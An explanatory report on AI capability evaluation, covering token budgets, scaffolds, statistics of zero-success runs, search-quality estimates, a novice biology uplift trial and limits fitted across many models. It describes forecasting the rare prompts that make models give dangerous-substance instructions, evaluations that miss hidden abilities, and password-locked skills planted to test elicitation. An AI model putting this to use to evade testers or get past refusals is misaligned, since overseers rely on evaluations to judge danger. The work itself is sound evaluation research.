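Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

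and the curve for N runs is the average,

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N.

If three of ten runs succeed, after 200,000, 900,000 and 6 million tokens, the curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens and 30% at 10 million. A test limited to 1 million tokens would have reported 20%. Like the measured lower bound, the curve can never fall.

A run counts as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. The curve therefore shows what the model can produce for someone who can recognise a correct answer. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

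The table gives the average gain, in points, when the budget is raised from the one evaluators usually allow to the one used in this study. Where usual budgets vary, the gain is measured from the highest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain | Still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | Mostly the newer models |
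| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | Some, in no clear pattern |
| HealthBench (medical conversations, with partial credit) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | None |

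On the top two benchmarks, the figure after the ± is nearly as large as the gain, so any one model's gain may be far from the average. The FrontierMath result is also based on only twelve problems.

The two smallest gains have different explanations. On HealthBench, the score barely rose even though the budget grew more than six-hundredfold. On SWE-Bench Pro, evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens, so the new budget was less than twice as large. But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Models can benefit from long runs on these tasks, and the usual tests already capture most of that benefit.

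To decide whether a curve was still rising, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full token budget with the score at half of it. They counted a curve as nearly flat if it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling. This threshold is low enough that on FrontierMath, where a model had 60 runs in each condition, one late success adds 1.7 points and puts the curve in the rising group.

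A flat curve may reflect the rules of the test. In the condition without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model was repeating itself, before it had used all its tokens. With another scaffold, the model might have made better use of the remaining tokens.

On HealthBench, one long run gained almost nothing from extra tokens. But when the researchers divided the same total budget among ten shorter runs and counted the best of the ten, the share of conversations with a good answer, meaning one scoring at or above the median, rose from 50% to 78%. They checked that unreliable marking did not explain the increase. The same division raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but added only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Whether HealthBench scores improve with more compute therefore depends on how the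 compute is used.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Letting the model submit further answers added 25 points when it was told whether each one was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. An outsider could get the larger gain only on tasks where they can check the answers. A programmer can run code to see if it works, but someone asking an open medical question usually has no such check.

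### Why a low limit can hide more of a newer model's ability

Tasks that take people longer tend to take AI agents more tokens. AISI found this pattern across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks by comparing the time a skilled person would need for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, although individual tasks varied widely. Tasks that take a person an hour took an agent millions of tokens.

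Suppose an older model can solve tasks that take a person ten minutes, and a newer one can also solve tasks that take a day. If the short tasks need 1 million tokens and the long ones 40 million, a limit of 2.5 million does not lower the older model's score, because it would have failed the long tasks anyway. But the limit makes the newer model fail the long tasks too, so the two appear equally capable.

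AISI's results on cyber tasks fit this explanation. It estimated the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimate from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models at the time. Progress among the leading models released over the previous year also looked about 60% steeper at the higher limit. These lengths come from a curve fitted to success rates on many tasks, so they are less direct evidence than a record of a model finishing a 14-hour task.

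In AISI's experiments with Irregular, an AI security company, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A test with the lower limit would have missed abilities that almost any attacker could afford to use. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points, so further gains of the same size cost more.

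McFadyen and colleagues examined how newer models performed with large budgets. They counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of its runs solved it, so that a single lucky success did not count. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks, one of which was a set of 71 cyber tasks. They also solved those tasks more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench, but needed fewer tokens on only four of the six. With large budgets, then, the newer models mostly solved problems that earlier models had failed to solve, and less often solved the same problems with fewer tokens.

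On the 71 cyber tasks, the scores of all ten models that AISI tested were still rising at 50 million tokens, and nobody knows where they level off. AISI also tested five models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack in 32 stages that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Three of the five models' scores were still rising at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at a low score, and Mythos Preview, the newest, at a high one.

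The last result is a reason for caution about the general rule. Once a model can finish most of a test, a larger budget adds little to its score, so a fixed limit understates its ability less. On TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam, newer models tended to gain less from submitting further answers, probably because more of their first answers were right. Dividing the budget among ten runs also helped them less, and on FrontierMath it lowered the scores of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A fixed limit understates a newer model more than an older one when the test contains long tasks that only the newer model can solve.

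### The same weights in different scaffolds

An unchanged model's score can rise without more computation. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra's best scores on ARC-AGI-3 were 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that kept its reasoning, and the higher score cost about $7,000 less to obtain. ARC Prize used different reasoning settings for those two results. At the highest setting in both scaffolds, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. On games Astra solved in both scaffolds at the same setting, it used about half as many tokens in total in the second scaffold.

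The same kind of change helped GPT-5.6 Sol much less. Its improved score on the public games, 38.3%, was still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. The two models played different sets of games, so their scores are not strictly comparable. The likely reason for the difference is that a scaffold that preserves a model's reasoning helps less when the reasoning is poor.

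A scaffold can also make a model worse, and the same design can suit one model and not another. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that have to browse the web, read files and combine what they find. Each model had three attempts at each question in each of these scaffolds:

- ReAct
- planner-actor-rater, in which the same model plans the work, carries it out and reviews it in separate roles
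- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan and then follows it in a fresh conversation.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with planner-then-executor, at 86%. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 22.6% with that same scaffold, about half its best score. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 4 to 6 points across scaffolds.

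Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for more capable models. Among Anthropic's models, this held on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the choice of scaffold mattered most for Opus, the most capable of them. Testers therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make up for a poor scaffold.

The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the comparison mixes the effect of the tools with that of the design. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, so their best scores on GAIA may be higher than any of these.

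### Scaffolds written by stronger models

Until recently, people wrote nearly all scaffolds by hand. In 2026, several groups had AI models write scaffolds, then tested whether an older or weaker model did better with them.

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 build the scaffolds. Each builder received 195 sample questions with answers and could test its scaffold on them as often as it liked. The questions came from four benchmarks for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The researchers then tested each finished scaffold on 3,900 questions, without further help from its builder. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91% without changing the model's weights.

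Much of the improvement came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code. The best scaffolds sorted questions by type, tracked in code what each character had seen, and forced the answer into the required format. On one benchmark, BigToM, the builders found that fixed rules could produce the answers, so that score largely reflects those rules. Qian and colleagues think the gains on the other three benchmarks came from making the model's task easier. The remaining errors were concentrated in the hardest questions, such as those about what one person thinks another believes.

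A scaffold developed for one model can also work for others. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a scaffold developed by automatic search with GPT-5.4. The researchers then froze it and applied it to other models on three benchmarks of office and computer-administration work. On ITBench, it raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 33.1% to 79.4% and GPT-5.5's from 50.8% to 78.7%. On two of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini with the new scaffold scored higher than GPT-5.5 with the ordinary one.

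Improving a scaffold doesn't always require an outside model. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that a procedure that revises a scaffold based on its failures raised the scores of three models on each of three benchmarks, with the model, tools and computing budget held fixed. GLM-5, a Chinese model, made the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps. Scores also rose on tasks the procedure had not used to find its improvements.

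Other researchers found that such gains can shrink when examined closely. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates the improvements from automatically written scaffolds by source and finds that most came from extra inference compute or from overfitting, meaning that the scaffold was fitted to peculiarities of the practice tasks. On tasks reserved for the final test, scores rose in 10 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark and fell in the other 6. For the smallest models, the scaffold became a set of rules that never called the model, so the model contributed nothing to the score. There were clearer signs in software repair that improvements carried over to new tasks.

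Sometimes a scaffold mainly helps a model finish. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) examines two small models producing plans. The smaller, with 4 billion weights, often got stuck in loops. A better scaffold raised the share of tasks on which it delivered a plan from 59% to 88%, which accounted for more than half of its gain. On tasks it could finish with either scaffold, its plans were hardly better. The larger model, with 9 billion weights, had already delivered a plan in 97% of cases, and its gain came from better plans. Both kinds of improvement raise the measured lower bound, and both matter to someone who needs a usable plan.

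### Why some scores barely move

Improving a model's scaffold can raise its score a lot on one task and very little on another. *SIA* (2026) applied automatic scaffold improvement to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With the weights unchanged, accuracy on a legal classification test rose from 13.5% to 50.0%, but the score on a task of speeding up a computation rose only from 0.105 to 0.120. Further training, combined with the scaffold, raised the second score to 1.475. Anyone who had tried only new scaffolds might have concluded that the model could not produce the faster program.

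Gains have tended to be largest where the first set-up kept the model from using an ability it already had. CyberSecEval 2 gave GPT-4 Turbo no chance to reason, and the standard scaffold for ARC-AGI-3 discarded Astra's reasoning after every move. METR's additions raised scores much less when it started from a sensible scaffold and a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. A large gain may therefore reflect a poor earlier test, and improving the test again may not produce another.

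AISI finds that extra compute helps most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. This would explain why long runs raised scores on cyber tasks but not on medical conversations. However, scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose considerably even without feedback, so feedback doesn't explain everything.

Published gains are also not a fair sample of all attempts. Researchers have more reason to write up a scaffold that doubled a score than one that changed nothing, and benchmarks on which models already do well leave little improvement to report. The typical gain from another month's work on a well-tested model is probably smaller than these studies suggest. But the rare large gains are what overturn claims of inability, and the average gain across benchmarks does not show where the next large one will occur. To estimate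 how far a low score on a dangerous task might rise, testers have to vary the scaffold and the budget on tasks of that kind.

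## How much a run of failures shows

A run of failures can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the testers searched. The strength of the evidence is easiest to work out when every attempt used the same method.

### No success in n attempts

Say testers run a model n times on one task, with the same prompt, scaffold and budget each time. If every run has the same probability p of success and the runs are independent, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a long run of failures surprising. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%:

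(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n above about 30, this is close to 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in their own patients.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
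| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The upper limit is not an estimate of the success rate, which may be zero. If two models never succeed, and testers ran one ten times and the other 1,000 times, the first has a limit nearly 90 times as high only because it was tested less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use the upper limit in later calculations out of caution may do harm. It also notes that supposedly neutral starting assumptions can give conflicting answers. After ten failures, one common assumption puts the chance of success on the next attempt at 8.3% and another puts it at 4.5%. The article recommends openly stating what one already knew about the event and combining that with the data.

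The runs also need to be independent. If the testers switch off the randomness in the model's output, it may give the same answer every time, and a hundred runs then provide no more evidence than one. The scoring must also be able to recognise a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

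### Small success rates and many users

A model with a success rate of 0.1% would fail all of 100 test runs about nine times out of ten. Its users may make far more attempts than that. The probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which for p = 0.1% comes to 63% after 1,000 attempts and more than 99% after 5,000.

Showing by testing that such a risk is small takes a great many runs. Suppose a developer wants to show that 1,000 attempts by users would have at most a 5% chance of producing a success. The success rate would have to be below about 0.005%, and the testers would need some 58,000 failures in a row to bring the 95% limit down to that level. They need nearly 60 times as many runs as users make attempts, however many attempts that is. At the average of $10 a run that AISI paid in its long cyber tests, 58,000 runs would cost $580,000.

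A rare success is less dangerous if nobody can tell it apart from the failures. For example, few people could test 1,000 plans for a laboratory experiment to find one that works.

The formula also assumes that every task has the same success rate, but rates differ between tasks. If a model solves half the tasks 1% of the time and the other half never, its average success rate is 0.5%. Putting 0.5% into the formula predicts success on 99% of tasks after 1,000 attempts at each, but the true figure is 50%, and more attempts won't raise it. Testers can see this levelling off if they plot the share of tasks solved against the number of attempts. But if a single task has no successes in 100 runs, they can't tell with much confidence which half it belongs to, because a task with a 1% success rate would fail all 100 runs 37% of the time.

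### From one prompt to many

All these limits apply only to the method the testers used. In the set-up where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02, thousands more attempts would have made that figure more precise, but they would not have shown that the model could score 0.71 with Glazunov and Brand's Naptime scaffold.

Testers can make a somewhat wider claim if they draw their prompts at random from a large collection. If they try 100 different prompts once each and all fail, the average success rate across the collection is probably below 3%. But one prompt in a thousand could still work nearly every time, and attackers can share it.

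In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of prompts to try to predict how well the best prompt in a much larger collection would work. They tested Anthropic's models with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Anthropic trains its models to refuse such requests, so the rare event was mostly a failure to refuse rather than a display of skill. The same mathematics could apply to rare correct answers, though Jones and colleagues did not test that.

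For each prompt they measured the probability that the model would produce the harmful output. This carries more information than a single success or failure, because a prompt that has never worked may still have a probability well above zero. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches, which is roughly what to expect from the best of n prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

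−ln Q(n) = C / n^α,

where C and α are constants that they fit to the ten most successful prompts in the sample.

For example, if the best of 100 prompts works 0.03% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1.8% of the time, −ln Q has halved, from about 8 to about 4. If it halves with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the best of 10,000 will work about 14% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 37%. A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no successes.

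Forecasts of the success probability of the best of 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. That is a wide margin, but a count of zero successes gives no forecast. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler curve, fitted to all the prompts instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

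The forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues had a model write all the prompts from the same instructions, and extrapolated to at most about 1,000 times the sample size. They did not study attackers who change their approach after it fails. Such an attacker soon uses prompts from a different source, and so does anyone who builds a new scaffold.

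### The value of a search that found nothing

To judge methods unlike the ones they ran, testers need to know how good their search was. Let q be the probability, before the search, that a sufficient method exists, meaning one that would get the model to the threshold. Let d be the probability that the search would have found such a method if there was one. If the search finds nothing, the probability that a sufficient method exists becomes

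q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

In an imaginary group of 100 models with q = 0.3, a sufficient method exists for 30. A search with d = 0.5 finds it for 15 of them and misses it for the other 15. The search therefore fails for 85 models in total, 15 of which (18%) can still reach the threshold. With d = 0.9, the search misses the method for only three models, and the proportion falls to 3 in 73, or 4%.

| Probability before the search | After failure, d = 0.1 | After failure, d = 0.5 | After failure, d = 0.9 |
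|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 60% | 57% | 43% | 13% |

The failure of a weak search is little evidence that the model lacks the capability, however many runs the search contains. Ten thousand runs of one poor scaffold may have a lower d than fifty runs spread across five good ones.

The calculation is simpler in odds, because a failed search multiplies the odds by 1 − d. If d is 0.5, odds of 3 to 7 become 1.5 to 7. People will often disagree about q, so testers can report d, with their reasons for it, and let readers apply it to their own starting odds.

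Search planners use the same reasoning to look for lost ships. When the US Navy searched for the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968, its planners divided the sea into squares and used the depth of the water to estimate how likely they were to find the wreck in each square if it was there. AI testers have no comparable data on the methods they haven't tried, so their values of d are much less certain.

The formula also counts each search only as a success or a failure. If the threshold is 40%, searches with best scores of 39% and 2% both count as failures, but the first gives far more reason to think that a slightly better method would succeed. Testers should consider near misses as well as d.

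### Estimating the quality of a search

Developers can estimate d by planting capabilities and checking whether the search finds them. A developer could train copies of a model to show a certain skill only when the prompt contains a secret password, then give the copies to testers who don't know the password. If the testers bring out the skill in all 20 copies, the limit for zero events puts their miss rate at no more than 14%, so d is at least 86% for skills of that kind. With d at 86%, a failed search would reduce a 30% probability that a model has the skill to about 6%.

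Testers who are good at unlocking password-protected skills may still be poor at drawing out the skills of an ordinary model. A skill behind a password is already complete, whereas an ordinary model may have fragments of a skill that work only once someone combines them with tools, a checker and plenty of time to work.

Comparing the results of two independent teams gives another estimate of d. Suppose both teams work on the same 100 hard but harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous one. Team A gets the model to solve 20 and team B gets it to solve 25, with 15 tasks on both lists. Team A has therefore found 60% of team B's successes. If team A has also found 60% of all the tasks the model can solve, the total is about 33. The teams together have found 30 of these, so their combined d is about 90%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch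 and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The overlap between two teams' lists of successes can be used to estimate how complete the search was only if the teams search independently. Two teams that have read the same papers will find the same easy successes and miss the same difficult ones, so the overlap will make the search look more complete than it is. A developer who wants a useful estimate should choose a second team with different habits and not tell it what the first team tried.

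Combining searches has the same problem. Two independent searches with d = 0.5 have a combined d of 0.75, which reduces a probability of 30% to about 10% if both fail. If the second search repeats the first, the combined d is still 0.5 and the probability falls only to about 18%.

### Diminishing returns and the Good-Turing estimate

Testers can also watch how quickly a search is still turning up new things. If the last thousand attempts produced no new kind of success, further attempts of the same sort will probably produce few. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to put a number on this while working on German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Their estimator gives the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

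(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

If we take one observation out of the record, the rest will contain another of its kind unless that kind was seen exactly once. An observation whose kind was seen only once would therefore have been new if it had come last. The share of such observations in the record is a good guide to the chance that the next one will be new.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimator to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it enormous numbers of automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. The paper compared fuzzing to a survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input is a captured insect, and the input's path through the program's code is its species.

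Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on an image-processing library used in many web browsers. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the library had not crashed, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had turned up exactly once, and the estimate was below 1 in a million. Any input that caused a crash would count as a discovery, so the chance of a crash on the next input could be no higher than the chance of a discovery. Residual risk is researchers' term for the chance that the next input will reveal a bug when none has yet appeared.

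If the inputs were independent, the 3/n rule would give a much lower limit on the crash rate after 24 hours, about 2.4 in 100 million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging how complete the search is. Böhme used a related formula to estimate that after 12 hours the fuzzer had found 78% of the paths it could reach, rising to about 98% after a day and 99.7% after a week.

Testers of AI models could estimate the chance of seeing a model solve a new task the way ecologists estimate the chance of finding a new species, by counting those seen exactly once. Say they make 2,000 attempts, each on a random one of 100 tasks with a random prompt from their collection, and the model solves 40 tasks, 6 of them exactly once. The chance that the next attempt solves a new task is about 6/2,000, or 0.3%. If one of the 60 unsolved tasks is dangerous, the chance that the next attempt solves that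 one should be no higher. If the model had solved each of the 40 at least twice, the estimate would be zero. That would mean that more attempts of the same kind were unlikely to add much, but the model might still be able to solve some of the other 60 tasks if tested differently.

The estimate can be too high when discoveries come in groups. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program in which the hundredth input is the first to enter a long stretch of code. The number of code sections seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives a probability of 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one such section. There are only three, so the estimate is 3%. A simulated cyberattack with many stages raises the same problem, because one run may get through ten new stages after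 passing a single obstacle, and testers should count those ten stages as one discovery.

A search that learns from its own results leads to the opposite error, underestimating the remaining risk, which is worse for safety. Many modern fuzzers use earlier inputs to choose later ones, so their chance of finding a particular error rises as they run. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random inputs substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop testing when the intended level of safety would require a campaign orders of magnitude longer. Rewriting prompts after studying each failure is also a search that learns from its own results.

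A fuzzer's progress can jump even on a single program. Ten minutes into Böhme's example, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements. His extrapolation predicted that it would reach 71.7% by the fifteen-minute mark, but it reached 83.3%. After the first hour, most of the predictions were within a percentage point of the actual figure.

The biggest limitation is that these estimates don't cover methods unlike those already tried. Böhme notes that all his statistical claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. An ecologist who catches insects with a lamp can estimate how many species that fly to lamps have not yet been caught, but learns nothing about species that ignore lamps. Similarly, an estimate from 2,000 attempts with one scaffold covers only what the model can do with that scaffold. In the ARC-AGI-3 game where GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels after OpenAI changed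 two settings, repeated runs with the old settings could have stopped producing anything new without making the later success any less likely.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Failures by people using a model raise the same questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. Of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

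For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

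The models may still have helped, because a small trial may well miss an effect that exists. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, explains that a conventional significance test can count against the hypothesis of no effect but never in favour of it. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers have to state the smallest effect that would matter and show that the data exclude it.

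This trial doesn't rule out a useful effect. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. If a doubling is enough to matter for safety, the trial hasn't shown that the effect is too small to matter.

The reason is that so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 450 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting that increase.

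That 36% is the value of d here. Suppose someone thought before the trial that there was a 30% chance that AI doubled the odds of success and a 70% chance that it made no difference. Learning only that the result was not significant should lower the 30% to about 22%.

The trial was much more informative about how often novices with AI succeed at all. Four of the 77 succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. The plan's assumption that 40% would succeed was clearly wrong. A group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27%, which was very probably wrong too.

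Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which gave them more successes to analyze. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Still, a modest benefit fits the combined data better than no benefit, and a tripling of the success rate on a typical task looks unlikely.

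Partial progress supports the same conclusion. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA, a task in which the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. A safety case that cited only the main measure would omit these results.

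The trial's results also apply only to the ways its participants used the models. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Better use might have produced better results. But the people who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them less, so more use of the same kind would probably not have been enough. Hong and colleagues caution that newer models, specialised biology tools and more experienced users could change the outcome, and that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

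## What could support a lasting upper limit

Even a thorough search covers only the methods that the testers thought of and had the resources to try. A developer claiming that a model will still lack a capability in a year needs evidence that does not depend on listing the possible methods.

### Why failed tests are not enough

Barnett and Thiergart argue that failed tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because further training or a new scaffold may turn a failure into a success. They call this a fundamental limitation of the current paradigm of judging capabilities from observed behaviour. More thorough behavioural tests can raise the lower bound but can't set an upper one.

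Claims that a model lacks a capability go out of date faster than demonstrations of capability when failed runs are the only evidence for them. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the model's performance could still improve, which varies between models. METR's improvements to a well-trained GPT-4, for instance, produced no statistically significant gain. Testers can also estimate how good their search for capabilities was, for example by planting skills in a model and checking whether the search finds them, but the estimate holds only for skills and methods like the ones they tried.

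Some developers have tried to get around this problem by testing for easier skills, reasoning that a model that can't yet do the easier task must be some distance from the dangerous one. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* both discussed such a "safety buffer". Barnett and Thiergart reply that models need not acquire the easier capability first, and that a better elicitation method could raise scores on both tasks at the same time. A low score on the easier task is also only a measured lower bound on what the model can do.

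Testers can better support an upper limit when they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. A limit on what outsiders can get from the model could then last as long as the advantage does. But the limit would depend on computer security, and Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models.

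To support a lasting upper limit, a developer needs other evidence, which could come from a pattern across thousands of models, a serious attempt to train the model on the task, knowledge of what its training data left out, or a mathematical proof.

### Limits fitted across many models

Models trained with more compute usually score higher. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used this pattern to estimate the highest score developers can expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. They collected the scores of about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. Many are different post-trained versions of the same pre-trained model.

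The highest score at each budget would be a poor guide, because a few models always have unusually high scores. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the 98th percentile, the score that 98% of models with that budget do not exceed. For a training budget C, they fitted an S-shaped curve,

B(C) = y₀ + h × σ(a + b log₁₀ C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here y₀ is the score at very small budgets, h is the height of the rise, and a and b determine where the rise happens and how steep it is. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of the models lie above it. At a budget of 10²⁴ operations, for example, the limit is 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test that depends mostly on knowledge.

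To test whether the limits last, Zhang and colleagues sorted models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the last of which ended in March 2025. They fitted a curve to the models of one period and measured what share of the next period's models fell below it. If the limit had not moved, the share should be 98%. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the actual share stayed within 2 points of that figure. On the mathematics problems, the limit kept rising, and too many of the newer models scored above the old curve. The best scores from a further 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, stayed below the old curves, with exceptions mainly in mathematics.

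The curve is meant to have 98% of new models below it, so a coverage error of 2 points can double the share above it, from 2% to 4%. A company planning a training budget can accept that error, but someone assessing danger is worried about the models above the curve. Each period after the first also lasted only three months. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the curves missed their target coverage by 2.2 points in the next period, while a flat line that ignored compute missed it by 3.6. The curves may have succeeded partly because most limits move little in three months.

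Over the whole span of the data, limits for models of a given size moved a long way. Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile for models with 13 billion weights at the earliest and latest dates:

| Benchmark | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.15 | 0.52 |

These are values of a fitted formula, not records set by particular models. They are also hard to reconcile with another finding in the same paper, that the mathematics limit rose mainly for models trained with a lot of compute and hardly at all for those trained with little. The two results may differ because the table sorts models by number of weights and the other analysis sorts them by training compute. A developer can use a lot of compute to train a model with only 13 billion weights.

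All these limits describe populations of models, not individual models. A 13-billion-weight model from 2022 still has the same weights, and nothing in the table suggests that a better prompt would raise its score from 3% to 94%. Newer models reached 94% because developers trained them differently. Even a lasting limit doesn't show what a particular model can do, because the curve is drawn to leave about 2% of models above it, and the model under test may be one of them. Zhang and colleagues also tested models with a standard procedure, so the curves don't show how much an elaborate scaffold would add.

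A fitted limit can still help testers decide where to look. If a model scores far below others with the same training budget, either its developer trained it badly for that task or the testers haven't elicited it well. If it is already near the limit, ordinary post-training probably won't add much until someone finds a better method. Zhang and colleagues accept that a new kind of training or network design could raise the limit at the same compute. They would detect this only after the old limit had failed, when too many new models scored above the curve.

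Upper limits may last longer on tests that depend on knowledge than on tests that depend on reasoning, because post-training seems to improve knowledge scores less. Models straight from pre-training were already close to the limit for post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, but well below the corresponding limits on mathematics and instruction following.

### Training the model on the task

A tester who suspects that prompts are failing to reveal a skill can fine-tune the model on the task. If a little training is usually enough to bring out a skill the model has, a model that still fails after a lot of training probably lacks the skill.

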